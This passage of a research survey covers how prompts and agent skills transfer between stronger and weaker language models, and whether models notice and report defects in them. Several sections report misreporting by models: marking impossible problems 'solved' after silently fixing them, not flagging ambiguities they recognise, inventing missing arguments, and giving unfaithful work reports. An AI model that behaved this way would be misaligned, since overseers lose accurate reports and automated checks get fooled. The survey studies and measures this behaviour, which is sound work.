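normalised distance = 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40

Lan and colleagues illustrate the method with another pair of five-step runs that gives the same result. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but two runs of equal length can't be more than 0.5 apart, because pairing their steps in order gives a penalty of at most 1 per pair. A distance of 0.40 therefore means the two models did very different things.

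The distance is only a summary, so a language model diagnoses what to repair in the skill. It looks for five kinds of gap: a missing step, a step done to a lower standard, an extra step that fails, a different order, and a skill that only the strong model loaded. It groups the gaps it finds across 20 training tasks. A gap qualifies for repair if it accompanied at least one failure or, to catch latent defects, at least two successes.

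Another model then edits the skill, for example by adding a required step or forbidding a harmful one. The weak model repeats the tasks with the new version, and the cycle runs up to six times. The version that does best on 30 separate validation tasks becomes the repaired skill.

One gap between the models was in how they checked a finished spreadsheet. GPT-5.4, the strong model, reopened the saved file and looked at the cells it had changed. GPT-4.1 mini often stopped when a recalculation script reported no errors, and in one case it read back the wrong row. An earlier patch had encouraged it to recalculate, and it did, but this gap then appeared in more failed tasks than before. The next patch required it to reopen the file and compare specific cells with the request.

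### Before and after the repair

The experiments use three benchmarks. SpreadsheetBench has 200 test requests from online forums, OfficeQA has 70 questions about old US Treasury bulletins, and DABench has 150 questions about data files. The original skill for SpreadsheetBench was Anthropic's official spreadsheet skill, while OfficeQA and DABench each used two public third-party skills. The strong model was GPT-5.4 for the GPT family and Qwen3.5-122B for the Qwen family.

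| Benchmark | Weak model | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill | Strong model's gain from original skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-4.1 mini | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% | 8.5 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% | 8.5 points |
| SpreadsheetBench | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% | 4.5 points |
| OfficeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% | 4.2 points |
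| OfficeQA | GPT-5.4 mini | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% | 4.2 points |
| DABench | GPT-4.1 mini | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% | 4.0 points |
| DABench | GPT-5.4 mini | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 4.0 points |
| DABench | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 1.3 points |

The strong models always did better with the original skill than without it, but the weak model did worse in six of the eight configurations. On SpreadsheetBench, the same file raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.0% to 67.5% and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's from 48.0% to 39.5%. A ceiling effect alone can't explain this reversal.

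Most of the individual changes are small enough to be chance. GPT-5.4's gain on OfficeQA is three questions. Of the six losses, only Qwen3.5-2B's fall from 19.3% to 7.3% is clearly larger than chance would explain, if the runs count as independent samples. The pattern across configurations is more convincing, as is the 17-point difference between GPT-5.4's gain and GPT-5.4 mini's loss on SpreadsheetBench, which is about two and a half standard errors.

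The repaired skill scored 4.7 to 23.0 points higher than the original in all eight configurations. In four of them, it scored only 1.5 to 4.0 points higher than having no skill, so a developer could have recovered most of the loss by deleting the skill.

### What the strong model's own gain means

Lan and colleagues also gave the repaired spreadsheet skills to GPT-5.4. Its success rate rose from 67.5% to 76.5% with the skills repaired for GPT-4.1 mini, and to 81.3% with those repaired for GPT-5.4 mini. The 81.3% figure is not a whole number of tasks out of 200, so it may come from a different number of runs. Their explanation is that GPT-5.4 had been carrying out the unwritten steps inconsistently, and the repair made it more reliable.

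On that reading, the original skill was defective for both models and had already been causing failures on the strong one. A developer would have had little reason to suspect a defect, because the skill had raised the score. Comparing scores with and without a skill shows whether the skill helps, but not how much better it could be.

The size of the gain fits the original hypothesis less well. If GPT-5.4 had been supplying the missing steps itself, writing them down should have helped it less than it helped the weak model. The skill repaired for GPT-4.1 mini fits this prediction, since it raised that model's log-odds of success by 1.01 and GPT-5.4's by 0.45. But the skill repaired for GPT-5.4 mini helped GPT-5.4 more, raising its log-odds by 0.74 and GPT-5.4 mini's by 0.49.

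With the original skill, GPT-5.4 mini behaved more like GPT-5.4 on SpreadsheetBench but solved fewer tasks. Its average edit distance from GPT-5.4 fell from 0.227 to 0.111, though some of that drop may only reflect that both models now began by loading the skill. Missing steps are therefore unlikely to fully explain the weaker model's failures. The labels also don't record how well a model performs a step.

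Another possibility is that the repairs taught both models about the benchmark. The test tasks were separate from the training tasks but came from the same collection. The version repaired for GPT-5.4 mini contains a formula pattern for finding the latest few non-blank values in a row, advice on adding up category codes such as A2 and F3, and a warning not to overwrite sheets with names like "Desired Results". These look more like lessons from particular forum questions than steps a competent spreadsheet user takes for granted.

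Other edits fix what looks like an ordinary defect. The original skill required the model always to write formulas instead of calculated values, although some users ask for fixed values. The repaired version makes the rule depend on the request. Under the original rule, a strong model may have given users the fixed values they asked for more often than a weak one, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of this edit separately.

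A test on different tasks gives some idea of how well the repairs generalise. Each model used the skill repaired for it on SpreadsheetBench to answer 250 questions about tables from WikiTableQuestions, writing each answer into a spreadsheet cell. GPT-4.1 mini rose from 44.4% to 69.2%, but GPT-5.4 mini rose only from 75.6% to 77.6%, or five questions, with the same skill that gave GPT-5.4 its best result.

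It is also unclear how much the comparison with a strong model contributed. EvoSkill, an earlier method, edits a skill using only the weak model's own failures. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-4.1 mini scored 36.5% with EvoSkill and 48.5% with Skill Transfer, but GPT-5.4 mini scored 50.0% with EvoSkill, only three tasks fewer than with Skill Transfer.

The original spreadsheet skill was probably defective for both models, given the rule about formulas, but much of GPT-5.4's gain of 9 to 14 points may come from benchmark knowledge. Running the repaired skill on GPT-5.4 with spreadsheet tasks from another source would help separate the effect of the repair from that of benchmark knowledge.

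### Artefacts that suit one model

These results may instead show that an artefact suits some models and not others, much as Liu and colleagues found with equivalent tool schemas. If so, the weak model's failure is not evidence of a mistake that a reviewer could identify in the text.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measure the fit of a prompt with a *transfer gap*:

transfer gap = target's score with the source's best prompt − target's score with its own best prompt

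One experiment used an automated search to find a good prompt for each model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and then swapped the prompts between the models.

| Source of the prompt | Target model | With source's prompt | With target's own prompt | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.27% | 98.37% | −6.10 |
| GPT-5 | Llama-3.1-70B | 68.70% | 79.47% | −10.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% | −2.44 |

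The first row is the most useful because o3 is the stronger model, so lack of ability can't explain why it lost six points with the best prompt available for GPT-4o. All of these models are old, but there is no obvious reason why newer ones should have the same best prompt.

The harm Llama's prompt does to GPT-5 looks small partly because of a ceiling effect. In log-odds, GPT-5 lost about 1.6 when given Llama's prompt, while Llama lost about 0.6 when given GPT-5's. The GPT-5 estimate rests on very few failures, about five problems with Llama's prompt and one with GPT-5's own.

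The transfer gap can't be positive, because by definition no prompt does better on the target model than the target's best prompt. A negative gap therefore shows only that a better prompt exists for the target, not that the source's prompt has a defect. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to training data, tokenizers and message formats. Llama 3, for instance, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack.

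Some of the mismatch is systematic enough that software can correct it. PromptBridge collects pairs of optimised prompts for the two models on a few calibration tasks, has a language model summarise how the prompts in each pair differ, and uses that summary to adapt prompts for new tasks. For transfers to o3, this improved results on SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, by 27.39% compared with reusing the old prompt.

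#### How much detail a model wants

*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to change only a skill's level of detail and keep its content constant. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The concise version of one skill is a single sentence, "Search all surfaces and containers once before revisiting." The moderate version adds when to apply the rule, and the detailed version turns it into six steps with an example.

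If weaker models simply needed more spelled out, the smallest models should have preferred the detailed version. The opposite was closer to the truth:

- Qwen3-4B did best with moderate detail.
- Qwen3-8B did best with no skill, and all three versions lowered its success rate.
- Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B did best with the detailed version.
- Gemma 3 4B and 12B did best with the concise version, and Gemma 3 27B with the detailed one.

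According to Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B often solved these tasks with a short chain of actions, and the skills made it explore and deliberate too much. The weak model did worse because it followed the text, whereas *Skill Transfer* starts from steps that a weak model leaves out.

They then had a stronger model rewrite the skills for each Qwen model separately, guided by a profile of that model and its failures. On ALFWorld, replacing the shared skill with a tailored one raised the success rate from 20.0% to 31.4% for the 4B model and from 25.0% to 57.9% for the 8B model. The two largest models gained more than 20 points each.

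Some of the tailored advice is contradictory. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents often fail to match the colour a customer wants. The 4B model tended to pick similar colours, so its skill included an instruction to leave the page unless the colour matched exactly. The 8B model gave up too easily, so its skill included advice to buy an approximate match for partial credit. Each instruction corrects one model's habit but could worsen the other's.

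The WebShop results also show that a larger model is not always the stronger one on a given task. Without skills, the 4B model succeeded on 23.0% of tasks, while the three larger models succeeded on 2.8% to 6.6%. The larger models wrote long passages of reasoning before many of their actions and ran out of steps.

#### When a weak model's skill holds back a strong one

Skills can also do harm when they move to a stronger model. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) had models develop their own skills from scratch, then gave the finished skills to other models. During development, one agent attempted training tasks, another recorded recurring mistakes and solutions in a wiki, and a third used the wiki to propose edits to the skills. An edit stayed only if it improved the score on validation tasks.

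On SpreadsheetBench, skills developed by Qwen3.5-4B raised that model's success rate from 14.6% to 21.1%. The same skills lowered the success rate of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 50.5% to 18.1% and that of Gemma 4 31B from 48.3% to 37.1%. The small model had learned workarounds, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which helped it avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skills also required many small diagnostic steps, so Gemini could run out of tool calls before finishing.

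A developer who had tested these skills only on the weakest model would have approved them. Testing only on a weak model can also lead a developer to reject skills that would help a stronger one. Qwen3.5-4B's skills for OfficeQA lowered its own score from 30.2% to 28.5% but raised Qwen3.6-27B's from 42.1% to 52.9%. The small model lost track of the search instructions in long documents, whereas the larger one could follow them.

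### Evidence that artefacts often transfer well

The same experiments contain many more successful transfers than failures. When the models in *WikiSkill* are ranked by their average scores without skills, 25 of 26 transfers from a stronger model to a weaker one scored higher than using no skill, as did 24 of 30 in the other direction. Apart from the two large losses on spreadsheets, the failed transfers from weaker to stronger models lowered the score by about a point or less.

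This contrasts with *Skill Transfer*, which found losses in six of eight configurations. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-4B on SpreadsheetBench. Anthropic's official skill lowered its success rate from 22.0% to 15.5%, while skills developed by Qwen3.6-27B raised it from 14.6% to 33.0%. The different scores without skills show that the setups differ, but a small model can evidently benefit from a larger model's skill.

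The most likely reason for the contrast is where the skills came from. Tang and colleagues developed theirs on training tasks from the same benchmark and discarded edits that didn't improve the score. Anthropic's is a general skill for many kinds of spreadsheet work. This comparison also makes it more plausible that knowledge of the benchmark produced part of GPT-5.4's gain from the repaired skill.

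#### Shared preferences among prompts

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *S2LPP* that models of different sizes are often most accurate with the same wording. They had ChatGPT write ten versions of a question for each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace, and recorded which version gave each model its highest accuracy. On one dataset with three types of fact, the same version was best for the smaller and larger Llama 3 models for all three. The same was true among the DeepSeek-R1 models.

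Agreement was lower across model families. On 41 other types of fact, nine models each picked the same best version as GPT-3.5 in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with about 10% expected from random choices among ten versions.

Cheng and colleagues used this to save money by choosing a large model's prompt with a small model. They tested the ten versions on 100 examples with Llama-2-7B, then ran the best one on GPT-3.5. On the two question-answering datasets, this achieved about 84% and 61% of the improvement over an average prompt that they could have got by testing the versions on GPT-3.5 itself. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence implies another, it achieved only 25%.

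These are old models. The candidates were all short questions with the same meaning, so the study shows that models share preferences among complete prompts. It doesn't test whether a small model can handle the same omissions as a large one, which is what matters for masking.

#### Skills from Opus on four weaker models

Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test with longer artefacts in *OPENSKILL*. For each task, their system searches documentation, code repositories and the web, writes skills from what it finds, and refines them with tests based on facts from those sources. It never sees the benchmark's own tests. The researchers took skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had written this way and ran them unchanged on Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3. They report that the skills transferred effectively.

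The weaker models scored lower with skills that Opus wrote using another method, AutoSkill, than with no skills. Yan and colleagues suggest that these skills were too closely tied to Opus. But the skills didn't help Opus either. It scored 24.7% with them, 25.5% with no skills and 43.6% with OpenSkill's skills. The problem was already visible in Opus's score, so this isn't a case of masking. In this comparison, a developer who kept only the skills that greatly improved Opus's score would also have chosen well for the weaker models.

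#### Eighteen configurations and hand-picked skills

The largest comparison, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ran 87 tasks with and without human-written skills in 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts each. With the skills, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Weaker models did not consistently gain less. The weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, rising from 16.0% to 20.1%. But MiniMax M2.7, the second weakest without skills, gained slightly more than average, rising from 18.1% to 34.9%. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 8.4 points. GPT-5.4 mini, which did worse with the original skills on two of the three benchmarks in *Skill Transfer*, gained 11.5 points here.

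These results are optimistic for a developer who downloads an ordinary skill. Li and colleagues selected skills from the top quarter by quality, with an average rating of 10.1 out of 12, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They also rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference.

Even so, the skills lowered the average success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. In transcripts from such tasks, the researchers found skills that prescribed an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the model would have taken by default, or recommended a solver that the agent couldn't debug.

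How much the skills help depends on the harness as well as the model. With the skills, Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. If a developer changes the model and the harness at once, a loss that looks like a mismatch between the skills and the new model may come from the new harness.

### Two standards for a successful transfer

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different standards. Yan and colleagues and Li and colleagues test whether an artefact beats having none, while Wang and colleagues test whether it matches the best artefact for the target model. The same transfer can meet the first standard but not the second. For example, spreadsheet skills from Qwen3.6-27B raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5% to 63.4%, but Gemini reached 76.6% with skills it had developed itself.

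The second standard depends on how good the target's own artefact is. Gemma 4 31B reached 56.7% on a mathematics benchmark with its own skills and 73.7% with those from Qwen3.6-27B. Optimising on the target model can thus produce a worse text than optimising on another model.

Neither standard establishes whether the text is defective. To find out, an experimenter can edit the artefact and run both versions on both models. An edit that helps both models suggests that the original had a defect for both. If the edit helps the target but harms the source, the two models need different texts. The repaired spreadsheet skill is an example of the first case, although an edit can also help both models by adding knowledge of the test. Yu and colleagues' results are closer to the second case, since the detailed version was best for some models and the concise version for others.

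The two explanations could both be true. The rule about always using formulas was wrong for some requests with any model, and the skill may also have been too long or too prescriptive for GPT-5.4 mini.

### What the transferable artefacts have in common

The clearest difference is between information about the task and instructions that correct a model's habits. OpenSkill's skills draw on documentation and other outside sources. In the ten SkillsBench tasks with the largest gains, the useful content included working scripts, quirks of data sources and required file formats, which even a strong model would have trouble guessing. Qwen3.5-4B's single-line Python commands and the WebShop advice on colours compensate for one model's weaknesses, so they lose their purpose when given to another.

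*A framework for prompt optimization and translation across foundation models*, from Amazon, uses a similar division. It treats a prompt's meaning as transferable and its structure and interface as dependent on the model, and it optimises only the structure and interface. On a workload of 128,000 labelled examples, the automatically translated prompts matched those written by experts. Even when the meaning is correct, however, the target model may be unable to use it. Qwen3.6-27B's skills for OfficeQA lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score from 30.2% to 25.4%, although they helped the 9B model.

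A skill's length and rigidity also seem to matter. In SkillsBench, compact skills raised success rates by 19.0 points, standard-length ones by 21.5, detailed ones by 14.5, and comprehensive ones by 0.7. These figures compare different skills on different tasks, so something other than length could explain the differences. But they are consistent with the evidence that long lists of requirements and irrelevant procedures do harm, and with the transcripts in which Gemini used up its tool calls on prescribed diagnostic steps.

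Most of these explanations come from researchers reading transcripts after they knew the scores. Yu and colleagues instead varied one property of the text, its level of detail, and found no simple rule for predicting the best level from a model's size. The patterns can help a developer decide which parts of a skill to suspect first, but they don't replace testing the skill on the target model.

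## Whether the strong model notices the defect and says so

A strong model that works around a defect could also report it. In the calendar example, the model could report at the end of its run that the schema omits the date order and that it copied the order from an earlier booking. The developer would then know what to fix before moving the job to a weaker model, and masking would do much less harm.

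Reporting is only one of four things that can happen when a model meets a defect:

- The model doesn't notice. The weak model writes 03/05/2026 and carries on.
- The model notices and reports the problem, in its answer or by asking a question.
- The model notices and repairs the problem silently. It works out the date order from the booking list and simply confirms the visit to the customer.
- The model avoids the defect without treating it as one. It copies the format of the earlier bookings out of habit and never considers whether the schema is complete.

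The model that followed Huang's undocumented date-window rules probably did the last of these.

| Outcome | Final score | Transcript | Cost log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice | Failure, if the defect changes something the grader checks | A wrong value, used without comment | Usually nothing |
| Notices and reports | Success, or failure if the run stops to ask and nobody answers | The report or question | Sometimes extra calls |
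| Notices and repairs silently | Success | The repair, if the model reasons or probes in writing | Extra calls or tokens, if the repair needed them |
| Avoids the defect | Success | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual |

A developer can't tell from a final score whether the model silently repaired a defect, avoided it, or worked from a sound artefact. A cost log reveals a repair only if the repair took extra work. Even then, a typical run may not show it, because the extra work can be concentrated in a few long runs, as Xu and colleagues found. An avoided defect leaves no trace in any of the three records, so a developer can find it only by changing something, such as the model or the information the model has.

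### Thirty impossible engineering problems

*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tests how models respond when a problem contradicts itself. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The problems in each pair differ in one value or assumption, which makes one solvable and the other physically impossible.

In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. Under the stated loads, the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading in the valid version matches this, but the reading in the impossible version puts the same end 2.84 mm lower than before. Two independent numerical methods confirmed every answer. The valid versions show whether a model can do the mechanics.

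Fourteen models answered both versions and weren't told that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it ended with "cannot solve" or withheld an answer. Separately, AI raters judged whether each reply named the flaw, without being told which model had written it. All numbers in the table are out of 30.

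| Model | Valid version solved | Flaw recognised | Impossible version rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 30 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26 | 29 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 24 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 20 | 20 |
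| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 26 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The seven models that solved the most valid problems recognised 209 of 210 flaws, and the other seven recognised 92 of 210. Strong models evidently notice contradictions of this kind. Solving more valid problems doesn't always mean recognising more flaws, though, since Opus 4.8 solved more than GPT-5.5 but recognised far fewer flaws. In 14 of its 30 replies, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the beam example, it took the gauge reading to confirm that the end had stayed down. All ten of gpt-oss-120b's rejections cited the difficulty of computing by hand.

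The models did not always reject a problem when they noticed its flaw. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 the model answered a corrected version and marked the original as "solved". Eight replies set aside the contradictory gauge reading and gave the answers to the valid version, so a test that compared their numbers with that version's answer key would have given them full marks.

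An engineer who read these replies would learn about the flaw, but a program that checked only the status, as automated test suites usually do, would miss it. The reply format also had a field for a reason, but in five of the 11 cases the model left it empty and mentioned the correction only in the surrounding prose.

#### How far the result extends

The high recognition rates may not hold for other flaws. Yang and Wang also tested models on 20 pairs of more routine problems, in which the impossible versions had flaws such as missing or contradictory data. The seven models at the top of the table rejected only 97 of 140 impossible versions. In 25 of the 43 misses, the model neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it. The kinds of flaw differ between the two sets, so the lower rate doesn't prove that models check routine work less carefully. But missing data resembles the defects in a faulty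 prompt or schema more closely than a beam that contradicts its gauge does.

Reporting can also change from one run to the next. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in its first three runs. When Yang and Wang collected replies again about a day later with the same prompts, it rejected 12, although it still solved 28 of the valid problems. They can't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its behaviour varies more than the first three runs showed. They didn't have raters read the new replies, so Opus 5 may still have noticed the flaws but reported fewer of them.

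### A place to report the flaw

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that has found the error and solved a corrected problem. In the new collection, Yang and Wang also tried a format that offered "flawed" instead and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The prompt still did not tell the model to look for flaws.

| Model | Impossible versions rejected, usual format | With "flawed" option | Valid versions solved, usual format | With "flawed" option |
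|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The new format probably did more than give the models a better label. Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned the flaw at all in most of its earlier misses, so listing types of defect may have prompted it to check. The format also seems to have a downside. Three of the four models solved four or five fewer valid problems, though each drop is small enough that it could be chance. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 also rejected two valid problems each, after rejecting none before.

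An explicit warning has a similar effect. On the routine problems, Yang and Wang combined the "flawed" option with an instruction to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data. The seven strongest models then rejected 135 of 140 impossible versions, up from 97, with two false alarms on the valid ones. These models can evidently find most such flaws but often don't check for them unless told to.

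It is less clear that a similar field would expose defects in a schema or a skill. A model can calculate that a beam problem is impossible, but a schema that omits the date order contains no contradiction. A model that fills the gap out of habit has nothing to enter in the field.

### Loud and quiet faults

Agents usually meet trouble in the middle of a job, when they also have a plan to carry out. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan tested whether they notice it there. He used 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service, and introduced one fault into each run:

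- A timeout, in which the tool returns an error instead of a result.
- A missing tool, which the environment reports as unavailable.
- A renamed parameter, so that the tool rejects an argument that its schema still lists.
- A corrupted result, for example a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

The first three are *loud* faults, because the agent receives an error message. The corrupted result is a *quiet* fault, because its format is as expected and only its content is wrong. Only the renamed parameter resembles a defect in an artefact, since it makes the schema false, but an artefact's defects can also be loud or quiet. The repair firm's missing date order is quiet when the calendar confirms a visit on the wrong day, and loud when the calendar rejects 25 as a month.

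After each fault, a language model judged from the agent's next words whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge didn't know which runs contained faults. A run counted as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a separate fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so that is the baseline for the recovery rate.

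| Condition | Treated the result as a problem | Recovered | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Corrupted result | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents noticed loud faults about equally often, although the faults required quite different responses. They missed 41% of the corrupted results. The true share is probably higher, because agents also reported problems in 26.8% of fault-free cases. If they complained without cause as often in the corrupted runs, they actually noticed only about 44% of the corrupted results.

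Even so, corruption hardly affected recovery. The faults in Kraishan's study altered only what the agent read, not the environment, so an agent could reach the right final state and still tell the user something false. A grader that checks only the final state would miss this. The cost log isn't much help either, since a corrupted result added only about half a step. In SPRING-5, about half of both models' wrong answers also gave no sign that anything was wrong.

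#### Reasoning models reported less and changed course more

The six models were three pairs, each a reasoning and a non-reasoning version from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and two Qwen3 models. The reasoning versions treated a faulty result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning versions, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

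Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model think of another course of action more than it helps the model check a value. The same pattern would appear if agents noticed problems and changed course without comment, because they were then counted as not having noticed. The data can't separate these explanations. The effect on noticing was clearest in the Qwen pair. DeepSeek R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran.

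These pairs are not the strong and weak models that matter for masking, and none of the six is near the current frontier. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which faults models miss than about whether more capable models notice more of them.

Kraishan also added a line to the two Claude models' prompt asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected, but it made no measurable difference. Yang and Wang's warning worked much better, perhaps because it named specific kinds of flaw and came with a place to report them. Their models also had a single problem to examine, without a longer task to keep track of.

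### Do stronger models ask more questions?

An agent can also reveal a defect by asking about it. Pu and colleagues, whose experiment with deleted information is described earlier, gave agents a tool to question a simulated user who knew the missing details. The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the tool. The tasks cover tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro).

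| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

How often a model asks for clarification depends more on the provider and the task than on the model's strength. Opus asked less often than the cheaper Sonnet on office tasks and equally often on tool use. Gemini 3 Pro asked more often than Flash on two benchmarks and less often on the third. All five models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

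The results for software repair fit the masking pattern well. Without access to the user, Sonnet solved 79% of the incomplete tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it could ask questions, it did so in only 11% of runs. A developer would have seen mostly successes and very few questions. Some of the missing information did matter, since GPT-5.2's success rate on the same tasks rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask.

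Pu and colleagues judged that 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs with questions included unnecessary ones, and a developer who sees many of those may stop reading the model's questions. The rate of questions is also easy to change through the prompt. Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Agents often made confident wrong assumptions when the task contained a vague phrase such as "the file", whereas deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to notice.

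The software around the model also affects whether it mentions a problem. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a test in which a user insists on something that the code repository's own documentation contradicts. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own harness and in all six in OpenCode, an alternative harness. Six replies per harness are too few for a precise comparison.

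#### Recognising a gap without mentioning it

Models often don't ask about gaps they can identify. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when given only the question, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases. Supplying relevant passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

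The paper's title slightly overstates how much the models knew. They labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. The models are also old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the newest). Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers and so discourages models from mentioning ambiguity, but they didn't test this.

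*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which tool-using agents tended to invent missing arguments instead of asking for them, much as the weak model does with the date order. Telling a model to ask may not solve the problem. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They had to train a model on when to ask and what to ask.

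### Inferring awareness from what a model writes

Most of this evidence comes from what models wrote, and a model may notice a defect without mentioning it. Xu and colleagues found no expression of doubt in 27 of 30 failed runs, but they counted only doubts that the agent had put into words. Kraishan cites earlier research in which reasoning models only sometimes mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. A transcript that never mentions the date order therefore doesn't show whether the strong model knowingly repaired the defect or avoided it out of habit.

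Evaluators have trouble making such distinctions even when the model comments. Kraishan first tried to separate agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away. His labels and the judge's agreed poorly, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. He then recorded only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, which raised agreement to 0.69. Yang and Wang's raters agreed more closely, at 0.89, but both were AI models, and no human expert checked their labels.

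An agent's closing report can also be wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged a claim in an agent's report and the agent admitted that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. If an agent reports that everything in its instructions was clear, that claim needs checking like any other.

The wording of a question affects what an agent reveals. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) examines agents that decide a requirement can be met in some way other than the one stated. Such an agent doesn't regard its choice as a mistake, so it may report nothing when asked to list its mistakes. The paper proposes asking the agent, just before it writes code, where it concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. A developer looking for latent defects could similarly ask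 which details the model had to assume, since a model can list an assumption without considering the artefact faulty.

The answer is still something the model wrote, and Kraishan recommends looking for signs of detection that don't depend on language. In the calendar example, the developer could hide the old bookings and rerun the strong model. If its output now contains questions or mistakes about the date order, the earlier successes depended on those bookings, whether or not the earlier output mentioned them.

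## Evidence from working systems

Researchers wrote, damaged or hand-picked most of the artefacts in the experiments described so far. Surveys of published tools give a better idea of how common defects are in ordinary artefacts, and companies' own reports describe what happens when a team changes models.

### Defects in published tools and skills

The largest survey covers servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which are programs that let developers offer tools to any compatible agent. The agent's model cannot see the tools' code. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,831 public servers in March 2025 and had GPT-4o mini compare the tools' descriptions with their code and list mismatches and omissions. An automatic procedure grouped similar ones, and the researchers sorted the results into 18 kinds of defect under four headings.

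They then tested how each heading affects an agent's choice of tool. For ten servers, they used a language model to write descriptions that were good or poor in one respect, without changing the code. GPT-4o mini chose a tool for each of 1,000 requests.

| Heading | Most common defects (cases found) | Chosen with a good description | Chosen with a poor description |
|---|---|---|---|
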